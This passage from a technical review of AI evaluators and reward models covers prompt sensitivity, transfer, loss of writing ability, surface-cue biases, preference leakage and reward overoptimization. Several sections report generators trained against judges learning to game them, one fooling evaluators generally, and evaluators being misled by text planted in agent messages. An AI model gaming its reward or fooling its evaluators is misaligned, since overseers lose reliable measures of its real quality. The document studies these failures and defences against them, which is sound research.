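When every training example has the same prompt, the prompt can't help the model predict the label, so a model that ignores it has the same loss as one that reads it. The pharmacy evaluator could also learn to ignore its prompt. If its developer later asks whether an answer is polite, it may still flag answers with unsupported claims. *Shieldstral* pairs one text with different questions, and so with different labels. This should prevent the problem, because a model that ignored the question would get many training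 examples wrong. Martin and Roger did not test whether this method prevents sticking.

### Transfer to new tasks

The same study also has the best evidence that training an evaluator on one criterion can help with others. Martin and Roger took the evaluator trained on cyberattacks and asked it whether an AI agent had done anything dangerous that nobody had requested. Although it had not been trained on such transcripts, it improved 75% as much as an evaluator trained on them directly. This may understate the transfer, because they chose the learning rate that worked best for the direct training.

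Training on less closely related tasks, such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative, helped less with the agent transcripts. But adding cyber examples to a small set of agent transcripts improved results even when the cyber examples outnumbered the transcripts 14 to 1. Adding cyber conversations in which the user's message contained text meant to fool the evaluator also made the evaluator harder to fool with similar text in an agent's own messages, although the size of this effect depended on the learning rate.

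Transfer and overflowing may be the same effect. An evaluator that has learned to detect harm in general will do better on a related task, but it will do worse when its user wants it to flag only one kind of harm.

Whether the evaluator sticks to its old task seems to depend on how familiar the texts are. It followed its new prompt on the agent transcripts, which looked quite different from the cyber conversations, but failed to follow a new prompt on familiar texts. Unfortunately, the most natural way to reuse an evaluator is to give it a new prompt about familiar texts. The pharmacy already has a steady supply of answers and an evaluator that reads them, so its next question will probably be about the same answers.

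Training on ordinary instructions after the verdicts largely repaired both failures and made the evaluator only slightly worse at its original task. Instruction data contains many different requests, so the model has to read each one. This is a second reason to train on the verdicts first, besides keeping them from being drowned out. Martin and Roger demonstrated the repair with a handful of questions, so a developer should still test the evaluator on familiar texts with a new question, including texts for which the old and new questions have opposite answers.

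### Can the evaluator still write?

The two studies disagree most about whether training on verdicts destroys a model's ability to produce text. Yoon and colleagues trained a model on classification alone and, after each pass, asked it for an answer in a fixed format. After the eleventh pass it could hardly produce a usable answer, and by the thirteenth it was writing meaningless strings of word fragments.

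They also report that, from the start of training, the written verdicts agreed less and less with the classifier's. This is weaker evidence of damage, because agreement would also fall if only the classifier's verdicts changed.

Martin and Roger found no loss on two general tests after training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 42,000 cyber examples. The tests were IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions, and MMLU-Pro, which has difficult multiple-choice questions.

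| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 59.5% | 59.6% |

Several differences in method could explain the contrast. Yoon and colleagues don't give the settings for their collapse test, so the table lists the settings from their main training runs.

| | *CLSGen* | Martin and Roger |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion |
| Source of the verdict | New classification head | Existing output layer |
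| Passes over the data | Collapse after 11 | Probably 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |
| Adapters | Rank 8, attention layers only | Rank 32, attention and feed-forward layers |
| Test of writing | Answers in a fixed format | General benchmarks |

Martin and Roger's fine-tuning did no measurable damage to performance on other tasks, even though they used a higher learning rate and trained more of the network. The differences in learning rate and adapters would lead us to expect more damage from their recipe.

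The classification head is a more likely cause. With a simple head for two classes, the score s depends on the model's last internal state h only through w·h, where w is a list of trainable weights. The derivatives of the loss with respect to h are:

new head: (s − y) × w

existing output layer: Σ p_v u_v − u_y

Here y is the correct label, u_v is the output layer's row for token v, and p_v is that token's probability. With the existing layer, the loss involves the whole vocabulary. If training starts to make a meaningless token likely in place of the verdict, the loss rises and the next update corrects it. The new head's loss contains no term for the vocabulary, so training can change h in ways that ruin the choice of words without raising this loss. In *CLSGen*'s design, the head also reads the state just after the word "Reasoning:", which the model has to use to choose the first word of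 its explanation.

Repeated passes could then make a small shift large, because cross-entropy keeps falling as the model grows more confident, even after every verdict is right. AdamW, the optimizer in both studies, usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in each update, so the sum of the learning rates is a crude measure of how far training can move the weights. One pass over the 42,000 cyber examples gives about 0.03. Eleven passes with *CLSGen*'s settings give about 0.17 on its 34,759 discharge notes but only 0.006 on CliniFact. If the collapse occurred on the discharge notes, longer training could explain much of it. If it occurred on CliniFact, the weights could move less than in the cyber study, which found no loss, so the head is the more likely cause.

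The tests of writing also differed. IFEval and MMLU-Pro prompts are very different from a cyber classification prompt, so they could miss damage that appears only on the training task. But after training on verdicts about agent transcripts, Martin and Roger's model got better at reasoning about such transcripts, which it couldn't have done if its text had collapsed on that task. It also wrote better summaries of the transcripts, more often mentioning the agents' dangerous actions and describing them as suspicious.

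Yoon and colleagues avoid the collapse by training the evaluator to write explanations and the head to predict the label at the same time, using the sum of the two losses. As in rejection fine-tuning, they keep only explanations that end in the correct label. After this training, at least 97.6% of the evaluator's answers had the required format.

If the evaluator consists of adapters on a frozen model, a developer can also switch the adapters off to get the original generator back. Lost writing ability therefore matters mainly when the same weights have to both evaluate and write, for example when a person wants the evaluator to explain why it flagged an answer.

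Neither study ran the simple experiment that would settle the cause, which is to train one model on the same labels twice, once with a new head and once with the existing output layer, and test its writing after each of twenty passes. Martin and Roger also didn't report how training for many passes affects their method, and Yoon and colleagues didn't try to restore a collapsed model with instruction data.

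## Surface cues and training a generator against the evaluator

Good answers often look different from bad ones. They may be longer, more polished or closer to the style of a particular model. An evaluator that learns these surface features instead of quality can do well on a test built like its training data, but fail when a bad answer has these features or a good one lacks them. Training a generator on the evaluator's scores tends to cause this failure, because the generator can raise its scores by adding these features without improving its answers.

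### How a shortcut forms

Suppose half the pharmacy evaluator's training answers are supported, and that 80% of the supported answers are long while 80% of the unsupported ones are short. An evaluator that judges only by length is right 80% of the time, and its loss falls from 0.69 to 0.50. If checking answers against the leaflet made it right 85% of the time, its loss would fall to 0.42. Judging by length therefore achieves 71% of the loss reduction that checking would, and it is much easier to learn.

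The evaluator gets the lowest loss by using both cues. If the cues are independent within each class, their log-odds add. Checking contributes log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 and length contributes log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39. When a short answer passes the check, the cues nearly cancel, and the evaluator gives the answer only a 0.59 probability of being supported.

If checking were right only 75% of the time, it would contribute 1.10, and length would decide every case where the two disagreed. The evaluator would still be right on 80% of a test with the same mix of lengths. On answers whose length is unrelated to support, it would be right 50% of the time, even though it had learned to check claims with 75% accuracy.

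### Tests for common cues

A developer can find a shortcut by changing the cue, keeping the substance the same and checking whether the score changes. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models this way in *One Bias After Another*. To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems, each with a correct answer of about 171 words, a wrong answer of about 184 words, and a padded correct answer of about 477 words. Padding shouldn't affect how often the correct answer beats the wrong one, but it did for all five models. An older model based on DeBERTa was no better than chance at the normal lengths, yet usually preferred the padded correct answer to the wrong one. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, instead penalized padding.

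A simple correlation between length and reward can hide overcorrection. One of the overcorrected models, Skywork-Llama-8B, still gave longer answers higher rewards on RewardBench 2, with a correlation of 0.27, perhaps because the better answers there are longer. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) rechecked a published length correction. The correction cut the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 when all prompts were pooled. But among answers to the same prompt, all four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter ones, and three had a stronger length bias than before. The within-prompt result matters more because methods such as GRPO compare answers to the same prompt.

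Formatting is easy to count, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts paragraph breaks, bold markers and exclamation marks. It also measures how many of an answer's words occur in the question. To test whether such features cause a preference, Li, Sun and colleagues had a model rewrite answers without their distinctive style, formatting or wording, then had the rewritten answers judged again (*Preference Leakage*, 2025).

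| Cue | Test | Measured effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Compare the rewards for a benchmark's answers with their lengths | Correlation of 0.61 in the DeBERTa model | Fein and colleagues |
| Fluency | Pair a correct answer with a better-looking wrong one | Fine-tuned judges were right on 17–47% of pairs | Huang and colleagues |
| Formatting | Remove the formatting and keep the content | One pair of judges' bias towards related models fell by 44% | Li and colleagues |
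| Position | Move the correct option through every place in the list | Results varied by 2–28% with position | Fein and colleagues |
| Set phrases | Put "I'm not entirely sure, but" before a correct answer | Accuracy fell by 23% on average | Fein and colleagues |
| The user's opinion | Add a wrong suggestion to a question the model gets right | Models switched to the wrong answer 24–63% of the time | Fein and colleagues |
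| Teacher's style | Compare verdicts with those of an unrelated judge | Win rates for related models up to 28% above the average of both judges | Li and colleagues |

### When the wrong answer looks better

LLMBar, a 2023 benchmark, contains ordinary pairs of answers and four adversarial sets in which the wrong answer looks better than the correct one, for example because it is more fluent or longer. Huang and colleagues tested that year's open judges on it. The table gives the share of pairs on which each evaluator chose the correct answer.

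| Evaluator | Ordinary pairs | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, 7 billion | 62.0% | 23.1% | 26.1% | 46.8% | 28.3% |
| PandaLM, 7 billion | 59.0% | 16.5% | 21.7% | 42.6% | 26.1% |
| Auto-J, 13 billion | 70.0% | 20.9% | 21.7% | 46.8% | 23.9% |
| Prometheus, 7 billion | 53.0% | 22.4% | 17.4% | 27.7% | 32.6% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 62.0% | 26.9% | 42.4% | 55.3% | 34.8% |
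| GPT-4, prompted | 93.5% | 64.2% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 75.0% |

The four open judges scored between 16.5% and 46.8% on the adversarial sets, where guessing would give 50%. A score far below 50% means that the evaluator can tell the answers apart but tends to choose the wrong one. PandaLM scored 16.5% on the Neighbor set, so reversing its verdicts would make it 83.5% accurate. If appearance always favors the wrong answer in that set, it must have decided at least 67% of PandaLM's verdicts, assuming PandaLM did no worse than guessing on the rest.

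Huang and colleagues suggest that generative pretraining causes the bias, because a model trained to write fluent, wordy text may also come to prefer it. Their evidence is that DeBERTa, an encoder that doesn't generate text, beat the open judges on all four adversarial sets. But DeBERTa still scored below chance on three of them, which generative pretraining can't explain, and GPT-4, a generative model, did best of all. Pretraining may contribute, but a likelier common cause is training data in which the better answers usually also looked better. Training the same model on data without that correlation would test this.

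### Preference for the teacher's style

A language model that supplies labels can also pass on its taste in writing. To measure such a taste, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of a small model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these "students" against each other. If a judge gives its own student a win rate of W and another judge gives that student V, the excess over their average is

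(W − V) / (W + V)

With W = 60% and V = 40%, this is 20%. The preference leakage score averages it over the two judges. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

| Writer of the training answers | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
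| A model from the same series as the judge | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series of the same family | 2.8% |

The effect was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama, and every large score involved Gemini, so some of the effect may reflect preferences particular to Gemini.

The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it is biased won't reliably reveal the bias. A small BERT classifier identified which of the three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of their teachers. In a separate test against human labels, paraphrasing the answers didn't reduce GPT-4's bias towards its students, but adjusting its scores with a held-out set cut the bias from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

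Li and colleagues tested prompted judges, but trained evaluators show similar biases. Fein and colleagues measured how much more typical each answer was of one language model than of others, and this correlated with the reward from all five reward models. The average correlation was only about 0.1, though it reached 0.2–0.4 for some language models. If the pharmacy evaluator was trained on GPT-4o's labels, its developer should therefore be wary of its verdicts on a generator that GPT-4o also helped to train.

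### Why a fixed test stops being informative

Suppose the pharmacy evaluator misses 5% of unsupported answers of normal length and 60% of very long ones. If 1% of the unsupported answers in the test are very long, the evaluator's recall is about 94%. A generator rewarded for passing the evaluator will learn to write very long answers. Once 80% of the generator's unsupported answers are very long, the evaluator's recall on them is 51%, although neither the evaluator nor its test result has changed.

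Training seeks out such errors. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. If training includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting generator π₀, the ideal result is

π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) × exp(score / β)

If two answers are equally good and equally likely at first, but the evaluator overrates one by 0.5, training with β = 0.1 makes that one e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the other. An error that affects one test text in a thousand can therefore dominate the generator's output after training.

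Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the resulting curve. A "gold" reward model stood in for people and supplied the labels for smaller reward models, which then provided the reward for a generator. The smaller model's score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows

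R(d) = d × (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and the starting generator, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. The score peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and is back at its starting value where log d = a/b. The second point has e², or about 7.4, times the KL divergence of the first. A penalty on the divergence did not improve the gold score reached at a given distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits generators trained directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

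The pattern persists with newer evaluators. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a generator to answer medical questions, using a judge's scores on a list of criteria. A separate gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, when the training score was about 60%. By step 600 the training score had reached 72%, but the gold score had fallen to about 28%. *MetaRubric* (2026) traces part of a similar gap to judges that gave credit for required information that the answer did not contain.

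### Reasoning judges as the source of reward

Liu and colleagues also used their direct and reasoning judges to train generators, with the judges' teacher, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. The direct judges had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and the reasoning judges had up to 8 billion.

Each judge then provided the reward for generators with 4 to 8 billion parameters, built on Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps on about 117,000 instructions that the judges hadn't seen. The reward was the judge's expected score, the sum of each possible score times its probability. Meanwhile, gpt-oss-120b graded the generators' answers to 1,000 held-out instructions.

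Most generators eventually received nearly the maximum score from their own judge. With the direct judges, the gold-standard score rose at first and then collapsed. A larger judge delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak, but neither a 14-billion-parameter judge nor a KL divergence penalty prevented it. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold-standard score kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

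When the researchers read the answers, they found that a generator with a very high score had learned to fool evaluators in general. It also fooled GPT-4.1, the evaluator on a public benchmark, into rating it above Gemini 2.5 at creative writing. The generator's rising score was therefore not evidence that its answers had improved.

Agreement with the gold standard on a fixed test didn't predict which curve a judge would produce:

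| Judge | Agreement on fixed test | Gold-standard score of its generators |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14 billion | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| Direct, 14 billion, with criteria written by the gold standard | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Rose, then collapsed |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, imitation first | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, imitation first | 89.3 | Kept rising |

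The third and fourth judges have nearly the same agreement but opposite results. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold standard's reasoning is essential. Alternatively, a judge that imitates this reasoning may also acquire the gold standard's weaknesses, so whatever exploits the judge also works on the gold standard. The study can't rule this out because the same model taught the judges and graded the generators.

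Reasoning judges also need a lot of compute in this role, because they grade every answer the generator samples. The researchers gave the judge and the generator 32 GPUs each, and the full training run took about 120 hours.

### Accurate verdicts and useful rewards

An evaluator's verdicts can be accurate but of little use for training. If a pass/fail evaluator correctly passes all eight answers to a question, those answers give GRPO no training signal, even if some are better than others. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this with the tie rate, the share of pairs within a group that have the same reward. If six of eight answers earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied (53.6%).

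They trained two small generators on medical and scientific questions, using prompted judges that checked each answer against weighted criteria. For each criterion, the judge gave either a true/false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. A stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the trained generators. Compared with verdicts, ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of generator, judge and subject. They also led to a higher average grade in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with gpt-oss-20b, the stronger of the two judges.

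That judge's ratings were nevertheless less accurate than its true/false verdicts in all four settings, as measured against the consensus of three stronger models. The two accuracies aren't quite comparable, because a rating that is one point off gets 90% of the credit. Many of the differences in the generators' grades are also small compared with the variation between runs.

A low tie rate doesn't guarantee a better generator. In one setting, asking gpt-oss-20b for only a verdict, instead of a critique followed by a verdict, raised the tie rate on medical questions from 34.8% to 69.4%. The resulting generators got almost the same grades, 0.323 and 0.321 on one medical test and 0.262 and 0.261 on the other. Each tie rate comes from a single run, but a gap this large should have affected the grades if ties were the main obstacle.

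Judges that gave the verdict before the critique produced the best generator in 12 of 16 settings. A critique written after the verdict can't change it, so any advantage over judges that gave only a verdict must come from the different prompt or from chance.

Zhang and colleagues also used judges to select answers without training the generator. Choosing the best of 4 answers raised the average grade by 7.8 points over a single answer, and choosing the best of 40 raised it by 17.2. The gain showed no sign of peaking, but best-of-n selection is a mild form of optimization. It moves the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 2.7 for n = 40. Reinforcement learning usually moves a generator much further.

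### Remedies and their limits

Paired examples that differ only in substance remove the correlation behind a shortcut, but they work only for cues the developer has thought of. Correcting one cue can also push the generator towards another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama generator on a reward model's score minus a penalty for length. With the strongest penalty, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the generator's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels. The researchers point out that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and that reward models give confident answers higher scores. Shorter answers may also have left the generator less room to work out the fact.

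They also prove that no score on a fixed set of texts can distinguish a successful correction from one that merely moves the bias, even if the true quality of every text is known. Their proof constructs four cases that have identical test results and differ only in the starting generator, yet training produces a different kind of outcome in each. They therefore advise developers to test a corrected evaluator by optimizing at least two starting generators against it, using a short training run or best-of-n selection. The test should track length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all the evidence needed.

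Fresh labels on the generator's current answers show whether the evaluator still works. A developer should sample from the answers that the evaluator passes, because any bad answers it missed are among them. Suppose people find 12 unsupported answers among 100 passed ones at step 200 and 30 among 100 at step 400. The 95% intervals, 7–20% and 22–40%, don't overlap, so the reward has become less trustworthy even if it is still rising. The developer can go back to the earlier checkpoint, or add the new labels to the evaluator's training data and continue. Retraining corrects the errors that the generator has learned to exploit, but the generator then adapts to the new evaluator, so each round needs new labels and a new test set.

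Other defences change the reward during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists ensembles of reward models and *Rubric Dropout*, which ignores a random part of the criteria at each step. It notes that such methods do not repair faulty criteria.

A separate evaluator, used only for measurement, can show when the training score and quality diverge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. Because this rule is stricter than a single judge, some gap between the two scores is normal from the start, so the developer should watch whether it widens. The training score can even fall while answers improve. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) gives less weight to rewards that a second view of the answer doesn't support. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this lowered the training score from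 0.564 to 0.549 and raised an independent judge's score from 0.271 to 0.317.

The evaluator used to measure results shouldn't be the model that supplied the training evaluator's labels or reasoning, because the two may share blind spots. An independent evaluator can also be wrong. GPT-4.1 had no part in training the judges of Liu and colleagues but still overrated the resulting answers. People therefore need to read a sample of the highest-scoring answers, as Liu and colleagues did with more than 100.
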